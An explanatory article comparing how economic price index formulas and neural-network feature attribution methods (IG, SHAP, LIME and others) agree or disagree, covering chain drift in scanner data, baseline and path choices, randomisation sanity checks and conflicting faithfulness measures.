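The two results in the last row are only similar. The index tests contradict each other, while the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to methods that satisfy their axioms, so proving one result does not prove the other.

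The paths also have different meanings. Prices and quantities move through time, so an economist can follow their actual path more closely by collecting weekly data. IG's straight line from a black image to a photograph doesn't represent a change that happened, so there is no actual path to record.

Intermediate values are also easier to interpret for spending than for a neural network. The cost of the old basket at new prices, p¹·q⁰, is simple arithmetic even if nobody bought that basket at those prices. But if a program combines half of one image with half of another, the network's output for the combined image may be extrapolation. Sun and Sundararajan limited their method to functions that are known exactly and to explaining past changes. They did not design it to make predictions, which a faithful attribution has to do.

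## How much does the choice of formula change the answer?

For tea and coffee, the Fisher, Törnqvist and Walsh indexes all give a price rise of about 39%. For the model x₁²x₂, IG gives the first feature two-thirds of the output and baseline Shapley gives it half. On real data, too, the leading price indexes are usually so close that choosing between them hardly matters, while popular attribution methods often differ on which features matter most, and sometimes on whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Both fields have exceptions, which help to explain the difference.

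### Official price statistics

Nielsen, Larsen and Boldsen (2022), in *Lowe, Young and Superlative Indexes*, compared formulas on 402 groups of goods and services from the Danish consumer price index. They calculated an index for each pair of neighbouring years from 2012 to 2018 and chained the results. With 2012 as 100, the Fisher and Törnqvist indexes both reached 103.06 by 2018, and the Walsh index reached 103.07. When they compared 2012 directly with 2018, Fisher gave 103.31, Törnqvist 103.38 and Walsh 103.40. Chaining changed the Fisher index by 0.25 points, while switching from Fisher to either of the other formulas changed the result by at most 0.09.

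Economists call these three indexes superlative. A superlative index is exactly right for some form of consumer preferences that is flexible enough to approximate any other to second order (Barnett and Choi, 2006, *Operational identification of the complete class of superlative index numbers*). A fixed basket tends to overstate inflation because people buy less of what has become expensive. In practice, a superlative index largely avoids this substitution bias.

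The direct Laspeyres index for the same Danish data was 104.23, nearly a point above the Fisher index of 103.31. Nielsen and colleagues give the Paasche index as 102.9, but the Fisher index is the geometric mean of the other two, which would then be 103.56. A Paasche index of 102.4 would give 103.31, so there is probably a misprint.

Statistical offices can't calculate a superlative index on time because data on current spending arrive a year or more late. Most use older spending data in a Lowe index or a Young index, which averages price changes using an earlier year's spending shares. Nielsen and colleagues report seven comparisons from Denmark, Canada, the United States and New Zealand, in which the Lowe index rose 0.11 to 0.26 percentage points a year faster than a superlative index. A gap of this size can occasionally change the sign of measured inflation. For Denmark in 2016, the Lowe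 index showed inflation of 0.22%, the Fisher index 0.10%, and a geometric version of the Young index −0.03%.

The United States publishes both kinds of index. The main consumer price index, the CPI-U, uses older spending weights, while the final version of the chained CPI uses the Törnqvist formula. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) release for October puts inflation over the 12 months to September 2026 at 3.7% by the CPI-U and 3.6% by the chained CPI, though the chained figure is still preliminary. There is no 12-month figure for October because the Bureau collected no survey data in October 2025, during a funding lapse. For the 12 months to December 2025, for which the chained figure is final, the rates were 2.7% and 2.6%.

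From December 2012 to December 2025, the CPI-U rose faster than the chained CPI by an average of 0.3 points a year. This small gap adds up over 13 years, so a pension that started at $1,000 would have grown to about $1,414 if it followed the CPI-U but $1,362 if it followed the chained CPI. In 2020, however, the chained CPI rose faster, by 1.5% compared with 1.4% for the CPI-U. As a result, inflation was higher in 2013 than in 2020 by the CPI-U, but lower by the chained CPI.

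Formulas that ignore how much people spend on each good differ much more. In an appendix to the Danish study, Diewert calculated three of them for January 2012 to December 2018. The Jevons index, a geometric mean of price ratios with equal weights, rose by 4.1%. The Dutot index rose by 5.6%, and the chained Carli index, which multiplies arithmetic means of monthly price ratios, rose by 9.7%. The tests help to choose between these formulas. Diewert favours the Jevons index because the chained Carli index can show inflation after every price has returned to its starting level, and the Dutot index depends on the units of measurement.

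### Supermarket sales

Superlative indexes can also be badly wrong, and when one is, the others tend to be too. Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2011), in *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes*, studied 65 weeks of sales from supermarkets in an Australian city, covering 19 product categories such as bread, biscuits and toilet paper. They calculated chained indexes from weekly, monthly and quarterly data. For the Fisher index, the choice of period altered the measured price change by between 0.28% and 29.73%, depending on the case. For the Laspeyres index, the range was 14.88% to 46,463.71%.

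In a 2009 draft by Ivancic and colleagues, the chained Fisher index for toilet paper rose by 0.43% over the 15 months with quarterly data, but fell by 1.39% with monthly data and by 20.14% with weekly data. The Törnqvist and Walsh indexes gave nearly the same results as Fisher throughout the study, so comparing the three would not have revealed that the weekly figures were wrong.

The cause is that people stock up during sales. Suppose toilet paper normally costs $1 a pack and a household buys 10 packs a month. In a sale the price drops to 50 cents, and the household buys 50 packs. The next month the price is $1 again, and the household buys only 2 packs because it has plenty left. Then it goes back to buying 10. Every month it also buys 10 units of other groceries at $1 each.

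| Step | Fisher | Törnqvist | Walsh | Laspeyres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale begins | 0.661 | 0.656 | 0.655 | 0.750 |
| Sale ends | 1.368 | 1.357 | 1.333 | 1.714 |
| Purchases return to normal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chained result | 0.905 | 0.891 | 0.873 | 1.286 |

All prices end where they began, but the chained Fisher index has fallen by 9.5%. As in the tea and coffee example, the fall in price gets more weight than the rise. Here, this is because the household buys less just after the sale than just before it. After ten such sales, the chained Fisher index would be 0.37 and the chained Laspeyres index 12.3, which shows how weekly chaining can produce increases of thousands of per cent.

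The drift can also go upwards. If the household had expected the sale and so bought only 2 packs the month before it, then 10 the month after, the chained Fisher index would have ended at 1.106.

Comparing each period directly with the first avoids the problem. In the draft, the direct Fisher index rose by an average of 2.00% across the 19 categories with weekly data and 1.77% with quarterly data. But supermarkets introduce thousands of products every year, so fewer and fewer items can be compared with the first period. Ivancic and colleagues instead recommend Gini's method of averaging over every available route, applied to the latest 13 months. The statistical office uses only the newest monthly change from each calculation, so it never has to revise a published index.

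An international manual from 2004 recommended chained Fisher, Walsh or Törnqvist indexes as the target for consumer price statistics. *Chain drift problem and multilateral indices*, a chapter in a newer guide, acknowledges that this advice does not always work well.

### Attributions for the same prediction

People who use attribution methods seldom compare the scores directly. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. By these standards, 21 of the 25 had often seen methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

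Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: the gradient, gradient × input, IG, LIME, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over many noisy copies of the input) and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression. One of their models was a neural network that predicted risk labels for criminal defendants from seven features. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders.

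The methods consistently fell into two pairs. Gradient × input agreed strongly with IG, and the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, but each pair disagreed with the other. We should expect this even for a linear model, since the gradient and SmoothGrad leave out how large each feature is.

Agreement was much weaker for a network that classified news articles by topic. For each pair of methods, Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method ranked most important and counted how many had the same rank in both lists. For most pairs, the proportion was below 10%. The articles averaged about 44 words, so two random rankings would match at about 2% of ranks.

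For images, how closely the methods agreed depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which switched the same image segments on and off, had a rank correlation of 0.90. On average, they shared 95% of their top segments and also agreed on the sign for 92%. IG and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is evidence about the methods only if they represent absent features in the same way and use the same baseline, path and kinds of altered input. The common comparison between a plain gradient and KernelSHAP fails this condition because the two methods calculate different quantities. By that standard, many of the figures from Krishna and colleagues partly reflect differences in what the methods calculate. The price comparisons are fairer, since every formula uses the same prices and spending data.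 But a user who sees two lists of "important features" may not know that they measure different things. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting attributions to 25 researchers and practitioners. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

Recent studies still find that attribution methods disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on models that predict credit risk. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features overall, but they ranked 8 of the 28 pairs of shared features in opposite orders, a Kendall correlation of 0.43. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. SHAP rankings were much more consistent across the models in the study, so the choice of attribution method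 mattered more than the choice of model.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies attribution to features inside a language model. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a large set of features with few active at once. A small classifier uses these features to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Across 116 features, the rank correlations between SHAP, IG and another gradient-based method ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, and the two gradient-based methods agreed most closely. The correlations ignore the sign of each score, so they could miss disagreements about whether a feature's score is positive or negative.

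*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses attributions to check whether a language model's written explanation relies on the same parts of the question as its answer. For 10,880 examples from a common-sense question set, LIME and a version of IG were each used to rank several candidate explanations by how closely their attributions matched the answer's. The two methods ranked the same explanation first only about 20% of the time. Training a model to improve the match measured by one method did little to improve the match measured by the other. A developer who reported only the results from the method used in training could therefore claim progress that would hardly show up under another method.

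### The figures side by side

No published study seems to compare the two fields on this question, so the figures below come from separate studies and have different units. For example, a rank correlation of 0.43 can't be converted into percentage points of inflation. The last column therefore compares the kind of change, not its size.

| Comparison | Data | Result | What changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
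| Fisher, Törnqvist and Walsh, chained yearly | Danish consumer prices, 2012–18 | 103.06, 103.06 and 103.07 | Size only | Nielsen and colleagues |
| Laspeyres and Fisher, direct | Danish consumer prices, 2012–18 | 104.23 and 103.31 | Size only | Nielsen and colleagues |
| Lowe and geometric Young | Danish consumer prices, 2016 | 0.22% and −0.03% | Size and sign | Nielsen and colleagues |
| CPI-U and chained CPI | United States, year to September 2026 | 3.7% and 3.6% | Size only | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
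| Chained Fisher with quarterly and weekly data | Toilet paper, Australian supermarkets, 1997–98 | +0.43% and −20.14% | Size and sign | Ivancic and colleagues |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Image segments | Rank correlation 0.90 | Order and sign, in a minority of cases | Krishna and colleagues |
| IG and SmoothGrad | Image pixels | Rank correlation 0.001 | Order, almost completely | Krishna and colleagues |
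| Most pairs of six methods | Words in news articles | Under 10% of top words in the same position | Order | Krishna and colleagues |
| SHAP and LIME | Credit risk, 2026 | 8 of top 10 shared; Kendall correlation 0.43 | Top features and order | *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* |
| SHAP, IG and a gradient-based method | Features inside a language model, 2026 | Rank correlations 0.42–0.80 | Order; sign not measured | *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* |
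| LIME and a version of IG | Explanations by language models, 2025 | Same first choice about 20% of the time | Order | *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* |

### Why small changes bring formulas together

Part of the difference comes from what the formulas calculate. The Fisher, Törnqvist and Walsh indexes always lie between the smallest and largest price ratios. If every price rises by between 2% and 4%, all three show inflation of between 2% and 4%. They can disagree about whether prices rose or fell overall only if some prices rise and others fall. Completeness limits attributions much less, because it fixes only their total. If the output rises by 1, two features could score (5, −4) or (−4, 5).

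The other reason is that prices and quantities usually change little from one year to the next. Barnett and Choi use the quadratic approximation lemma. When we estimate the change in a smooth function, the error shrinks with the square of the distance if we use only the slope at the start, and with the cube if we average the slopes at the start and the end. The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes each use spending from only one period. The three superlative indexes use both periods, and Diewert showed in 1978 that they agree with one another to second order when prices and quantities change little.

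IG and baseline Shapley give identical scores for every quadratic model, because a quadratic is the sum of a multilinear part and an additive part, and the two methods agree on each. Any smooth model is nearly quadratic over a short distance, so the two methods differ by at most an amount that shrinks with the cube of the distance between the input x and the baseline x′. Multiplying the gradient at the input by (x − x′) uses the slope at only one end of the path, so its difference from IG shrinks only with the square of that distance.

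The next table shows this for the tea and coffee shopping example and for the model x₁²x₂. In the small version of the shopping example, the price of tea rises from 1 to 1.1 and purchases fall from 10 units to 9.4. The model's baseline is (1, 1), and its input is (2, 2) or (1.1, 1.1). The gaps for the model are differences in x₁'s score.

| Pair of formulas | Gap, large change | Gap, one-tenth of the change |
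|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres and Paasche | 16.7% | 0.15% |
| Fisher and Törnqvist | 0.11% | 0.00001% |
| Gradient × (x − x′) and IG | 3.33 | 0.021 |
| Baseline Shapley and IG | 0.167 | 0.00017 |

Making the change ten times smaller reduces the gaps in the first and third rows by a factor of more than 100, and those in the second and fourth by 1,000 or more. But the scores also shrink, and rankings depend on their relative sizes. As a share of x₁'s IG score, the gap between baseline Shapley and IG falls from 3.6% to 0.08%.

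If the formulas agree because prices change little, they should agree less when some prices change a lot. This happened in Canada between 1996 and 2005, when average inflation was 1.77% a year by the Fisher index, 1.86% by Walsh and 1.90% by Törnqvist. According to Nielsen and colleagues, the difference came from the price index for computers. When the Canadian researchers removed it, the three formulas gave similar results.

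Second-order agreement also offers less protection than it seems to. Barnett and Choi describe a whole family of superlative indexes, one for each nonzero value of a number r:

P = [Σ sᵢ⁰(pᵢ¹/pᵢ⁰)^(r/2)]^(1/r) × [Σ sᵢ¹(pᵢ¹/pᵢ⁰)^(−r/2)]^(−1/r)

The formula gives the Fisher index when r = 2, a version of the Walsh index when r = 1, and the Törnqvist index as r approaches zero. Ivancic and colleagues cite Robert Hill's 2006 finding that the indexes no longer agree closely when r is large. For example, suppose a household always spends 0.1% of its budget on saffron, whose price rises 16-fold while all other prices stay the same. The Törnqvist index rises by 0.3% and the Fisher index by 0.8%. With r = 20, the index rises by 183%, because a large r gives enormous weight to the most extreme price changes. The identity, proportionality, units and time reversal tests cannot exclude the r = 20 formula,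 because it passes all of them.

The evidence on attributions fits the same explanation, but less clearly. Krishna and colleagues found at least as much disagreement for a neural network as for logistic regression, which is closer to linear. They also found more disagreement on a credit dataset with 20 features than on the dataset of defendants, which has seven. The second result is partly arithmetic, because two random rankings of the same features put one feature in the same position on average, however many features there are. Chance alone would therefore produce 14% agreement with seven features and 5% with 20.

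The mathematics also assumes a smooth model, but a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. If the baseline, the input and all the combinations in between lie on one piece, IG and baseline Shapley agree exactly. If they lie on different pieces, there is no reason to expect the gap between the two methods to shrink as quickly as in the table.

### Distant baselines and bent paths

A statistical office can keep changes small by comparing neighbouring years. But when someone explains an image by comparing it with a black one, most of the pixels have to change a great deal. The straight line between the two images can cross regions where the model behaves very differently, and the choice of baseline determines which regions enter the calculation. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), which tests attribution methods on simulated data, identifies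 the choice of baseline as a source of misinterpretation.

Changing the baseline can even change the sign of a score. In the model f = x₁(1 − 2x₂), raising x₁ increases the output when x₂ is below ½ and lowers it when x₂ is above ½. The output at the input (1, 1) is −1, and every baseline compared below has an output of 0, so the scores always add up to −1.

| Baseline | Path to the input | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
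|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Straight line, as in IG | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | Straight line, as in IG | −1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | Straight line, as in IG | +1 | −2 |
| (0, 0) | x₁ changes first | +1 | −2 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ changes first | −1 | 0 |

In the first three rows, x₁ has the same baseline value. Its score changes from 0 to −1 or +1 only because the other feature's baseline changes. In the last two rows, the baseline is fixed, and changing the path also changes the score.

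Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the straight-line path that Sundararajan and colleagues used in IG. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several of them and reports that the choice of path significantly affects the quality of the attributions. Guided Integrated Gradients changes the features with the smallest gradients first, to avoid steep regions where gradients are noisy. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Other methods keep the intermediate images close to real ones by using a model trained to generate realistic images.

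These designs have sensible aims, but they add to the number of defensible answers and differ in which axioms they satisfy. A method that uses the model's gradients to choose the path, such as Guided Integrated Gradients, does not satisfy linearity, because the path for the sum of two models can differ from the path for either model alone.

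## Do attributions that satisfy the axioms predict what the model does?

When two attribution methods disagree, their scores alone can't show which one describes the model better. To find out, researchers change the model's input and check whether the scores predicted how the output changed. Bilodeau and colleagues ran such an experiment because their theorem covers only the worst case, and trained networks might behave better.

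### Ten networks on each of eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit applications, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and drew 20 test examples. They used small networks for the tabular data and standard convolutional networks for the images. Average accuracy on the seven classification datasets ranged from 80% to 100%.

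For each feature they examined, they made 20 copies of the input in which only that feature changed, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The network's outputs for these copies gave the correct answers to two end-tasks:

- Recourse: is the average output higher when the feature rises than when it falls? The user answers yes if the feature's score is above a threshold.
- Spurious features: does the output respond to the feature? The correct answer is yes if the output varied more than in 80% of comparison cases from 100 other inputs. The user answers yes if the size of the score, ignoring its sign, is above a threshold.

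They compared the rates of correct and false "yes" answers at 40 thresholds. If a method is no better than guessing, the two rates are equal.

SHAP and IG performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but failed on others. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. The results were similar for changes covering 1% to 50% of a feature's range.

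Both end-tasks concern changes near the input, which favours methods that measure the model's behaviour there. SHAP and IG measure a difference from a baseline, so a test that reset features to their baseline values would have suited them better.

The rule for recourse puts SHAP and IG at a disadvantage even when the model is simple. In the model f = 3x, raising x always raises the output. But with a baseline of 0, IG gives x = −1 a score of −3, because moving from 0 to −1 lowers the output. Reading the sign as a direction is therefore wrong for every input below the baseline. In the tabular data, zero was each feature's average, so this rule could fail about half the time even for a linear network. Dividing the score by the input minus the baseline would correct the error, but Bilodeau and colleagues tested the simpler rule because published applications use it. IG generally did better when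 the baseline was each feature's minimum, which fits this explanation, since inputs are then hardly ever below the baseline.

The result on spurious features is stronger evidence against SHAP and IG because it doesn't depend on signs. Even in that result, a feature close to its baseline tends to get a small score, however steeply the model's output changes with that feature.

The gradient's failure on images is harder to explain, because changing one pixel by a tenth of its range is a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks learn simpler functions on tabular data. They also mention that very small changes to the input sometimes didn't change the computed output at all, so some pixels may have had almost no effect to predict.

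### Models with a known mechanism

More recent tests give more varied results. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated data from known formulas and derived the correct attributions from the formulas. Each of the three tasks had 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

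| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Task with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katakam's method | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| IG | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

SHAP beat IG on all three tasks and LIME on the last two. A method that doesn't satisfy completeness won, though its inventor also designed the test. The method multiplies the gradient by a matrix that keeps only the directions in which the model varies most across the training data.

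The SHAP result does not clearly support the axioms. Katakam used Deep SHAP, the layer-by-layer version that violates symmetry and implementation invariance, while IG satisfies both. The two methods also used different baselines, 200 background examples for SHAP and a single average input for IG, which may explain some of the gap between them.

Another problem is that the correct attributions describe the formula, not the network. In the two nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted noisy training labels perfectly but were only about 85% accurate on new data, so they may have used irrelevant features to memorise the labels. SHAP gave irrelevant features 41% and 50% of the total attribution in those tasks, and some of that could accurately describe the network. Katakam also calculated the correct attributions for these tasks by applying gradient × input to the formula, so they depend on one contested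 definition of a contribution.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set a network's weights by hand in *XAI-Units*, so that the network computes a known formula. In one network, the weight on a numeric feature depends on whether a yes-or-no feature is on. In another, some features add the same amount to every class's score. These features can't affect the predicted probabilities, so they should get zero attribution.

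Even then, people can disagree about the correct scores. In one of the hand-built networks, a feature's value of zero is informative, as a heart rate of zero would be, so the network's designers want the feature to get a nonzero score. IG with a baseline of zero always gives that value a score of zero, because x − x′ = 0. Similarly, we know everything about the model x₁x₂, but the scores (½, ½) and (1, 1) are both correct, each for a different way of resetting the inputs.

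### Tests on language models

Shapley-based scores have done well at identifying material that a language model ignores. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) adds noise to the inputs of several models, including a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The median Shapley-based score for the noise was 0 for every model, compared with 0.127 to 0.177 for random scores and 0.01 to 0.02 for scores that a language model assigned directly. The dummy axiom predicts this success, because material that never changes the output adds nothing to any group of features.

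That guarantee assumes that the same input always produces the same output. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that the Shapley axioms can fail when a language model chooses its words partly at random. If a program runs the model once for each group of features, a feature that has no effect on the model can get a nonzero score because two runs produced different answers.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compares attributions for features inside the small language model GPT-2 with the effect of switching those features off or strengthening them. It also uses pairs of sentences that differ only in an added or deleted expression of sentiment. Attributions identified the features affected by an addition fairly well, scoring 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For deletions they scored 0.520, hardly better than chance. This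 is a serious weakness for a user who wants to know what an absence contributed. A method that multiplies by x − x′ has this weakness whenever the baseline also represents absence.

Researchers also use attributions to find the internal components that a language model needs for a task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks components by their scores, overwrites all but the highest-ranked ones, and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains. The paper's method, which learns its scores through training, beat the next-best method by 45.9% to 343.0%, depending on the model and benchmark.

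The tasks come from the benchmark *MIB* (2025). *MIB* describes faithfulness as a fuzzy measure with no fixed limits, so it also includes a small transformer trained to contain a known circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. Researchers can then count how many of the right components a method finds, instead of relying only on what happens when they overwrite the components it leaves out.

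### Randomising the model

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers is a different kind of test, which doesn't require knowing the correct attributions. If the scores describe what the network has learned, they should change.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that random and trained networks gave similar-looking attributions. In a reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity to two choices in the earlier analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that IG must score as zero because they equal the baseline. When they corrected both choices, IG's attributions for the random and trained networks were uncorrelated.

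Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took up these objections in the expanded study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of networks one layer after another, starting at the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but not use to learn anything general. The gradient changed substantially in both checks. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and its pictures resembled those of an edge detector that uses no model.

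IG and gradient × input gave mixed results. Their pictures still showed the outline of a bird after several parts of the network had been made random, because both methods multiply the gradient by the input or its difference from the baseline. But the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone looking only at the picture could therefore mistake a random network's attribution for an explanation of the trained model.

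Later work weakened the case for using these checks to rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so highlighting it may be reasonable for both a trained and a random network. They designed tasks in which a trained network had to focus on one object and ignore another. In one task, each image paired objects such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label for the trained network and both objects for the untrained ones, so it passed the check it had failed before.

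Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify two further problems:

- Random noise gets an almost perfect result. Two noisy pictures have little in common, so the check counts them as a large change, although neither contains any information about the network.
- Randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, the output can't depend on it whatever the top layers do, so the dummy axiom requires a score of zero both before and after.

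Binder and colleagues also blurred image regions in the order each method ranked them. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and IG on this test, though all three had done better on the randomisation check. So passing the check is a poor guide to how well a method predicts the effect of changing the input.

Sarpong and Commey treat randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, and researchers now use them more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes one only as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops the measure of visual similarity that Binder and colleagues criticised. The result of a check also depends on how researchers compare the attributions before and after randomisation. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, IG's attributions changed more than those of the other methods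 after complete randomisation. Another method's attributions scored 0.963 out of 1 on one measure of similarity to the originals, but its most important image patches overlapped with the original ones only about as often as they would by chance.

### Three measures of faithfulness

Researchers who test attributions by changing the input often use one of three measures. Let s(x) be the model's score on input x for the class it predicts, and let R be the set of features that are important according to an explanation, such as the two with the highest attributions. Then s(only R) is the model's score when the other features are removed, and s(without R) is its score when R is removed.

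*Comprehensiveness* measures how much the score drops without the important features, so higher is better:

s(x) − s(without R)

*Sufficiency* measures how much it drops when only those features remain, so lower is better:

s(x) − s(only R)

*Infidelity* tests the attribution's numbers as predictions. A change I, drawn from a chosen distribution, is subtracted from the input, and infidelity is the average squared error in the predicted drop:

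E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ·I is the sum of each score multiplied by the change in its feature. Lower is better.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, all equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. The model's score is 20 with all four present, and removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions, using single-feature resets for infidelity and the top two features for the other measures.

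| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one measure. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) perfectly predicts the effect of resetting any one feature, but it is the worst on both other measures because the features interact. Features 3 and 4 matter least individually, yet resetting both lowers the model's score by 19, while resetting features 1 and 2 lowers it by only 14.

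Shanklin and colleagues don't think better measurement will settle such conflicts, because the measures test different claims. They propose that anyone who evaluates an explanation should state and justify three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The justification should come from the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

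They apply this to the Wells Fargo procedure for choosing the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved profile, such as its designers' example of one at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the applicant needs to know why they fell short of it. An example in official guidance supports this by comparing the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

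The law is less helpful when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the model's default-risk score by 4, but only together. Missed payments independently raise it by 3, and recent credit applications by 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice listing the top two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. But a longer credit history or lighter use of credit would be enough to take the whole 4 off the score, whereas fixing the missed payments would take off only 3 and fixing the recent applications 2.5. An applicant whose credit use the lender had recorded wrongly would have no reason, from this notice, to check that record.

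Ranking factors by their individual effects isn't a complete solution either. If the model applies a single penalty when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of method open but say that a lender should have to defend it. This is useful because it exposes the judgement behind a faithfulness score, although two lenders could still defend different choices.

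### Winning by construction

The choice of altered inputs can determine the test's result. For the model x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), resetting one or both features to the baseline lowers the output by 1. The table gives the infidelity of four attributions under three choices of resets.

| Attribution | One feature at a time | Both together | All three resets equally |
|---|---|---|---|
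| (1, 1), from gradient × input | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (½, ½), from IG and baseline Shapley | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| (⅔, ⅔) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

IG and baseline Shapley predict the model's change perfectly when both features change together, but so does the arbitrary attribution (1, 0). When all three resets count equally, the best possible attribution is (⅔, ⅔), which no method in the earlier sections gives.

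The column for resetting both features is circular as a test of complete methods. When every feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, and the test resets them all at once, φ·I is the sum of the scores. Infidelity then becomes

(Σφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x′)))²

which is the squared violation of completeness. Every complete method gets a perfect result, whatever the model and however it divides the total. For 3x₁ + 2x₂, the scores (0, 5) pass as easily as (3, 2), though they wrongly predict that resetting x₁ has no effect. A good result here confirms only that the program implements its formula correctly.

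Circularity can be harder to notice. Shanklin and colleagues score the faithfulness of the lender's notices by the correlation between the drop in the risk measure and the share of named factors in each reset. If the test draws groups of factors with the weights of the Shapley formula, the notice with the largest baseline Shapley scores always scores highest. A lender could then call its procedure the most faithful available, but the claim would be true by definition. Shanklin and colleagues present the construction as a way to reveal the procedure's assumptions, not as evidence that the procedure works.

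### Inputs the model has never seen

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and many forms of infidelity depend on removing features, which may produce inputs unlike any the model has seen. This is especially a problem for sufficiency. If an explanation selects five words from a 44-word article, the test runs the model on those five disconnected words alone. A fall in the score could mean that the explanation missed something important, or that the model responds unpredictably to fragments.

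Researchers have tried to limit the problem in several ways. Binder and colleagues replaced image regions with blurred versions to keep the images more realistic, though they acknowledge that such tests still move towards implausible inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues changed one feature by a small amount, which is safer than deleting it, but their procedure as described would give a black pixel negative brightness in half of the copies, and no real image contains such a pixel. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead defines faithfulness in a way that requires the model's training to cover the altered inputs.

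Another approach is to remove the features and then retrain the model, so that the altered data are no longer unfamiliar to it. Katakam did this with two real datasets, on income and credit card default. He replaced up to half of the highest-ranked features with their averages, retrained the network and measured how quickly its accuracy fell. SHAP, IG, gradient × input, LIME and Katakam's own method produced nearly the same result. IG was slightly ahead on income, and LIME was slightly ahead on credit card default.

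However, retraining produces a different model from the one the user wanted explained. If a dataset contains two copies of a feature and the original model uses only one, the retrained model can switch to the other without losing accuracy. The test would then suggest that the original model's most important feature didn't matter. The test also ranks features by average importance across the dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation for one applicant was right.

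### Do the axioms go with better results?

Comparing IG with gradient × input nearly isolates the effect of completeness, since gradient × input with a baseline of zero satisfies the other four axioms. In Katakam's tests, IG's advantage in rank correlation was 0.038 on the linear task and at most 0.003 on the others. SHAP led IG by 0.034 to 0.108, even though the version Katakam used satisfies fewer of the axioms, so the axioms don't explain how the three methods rank.

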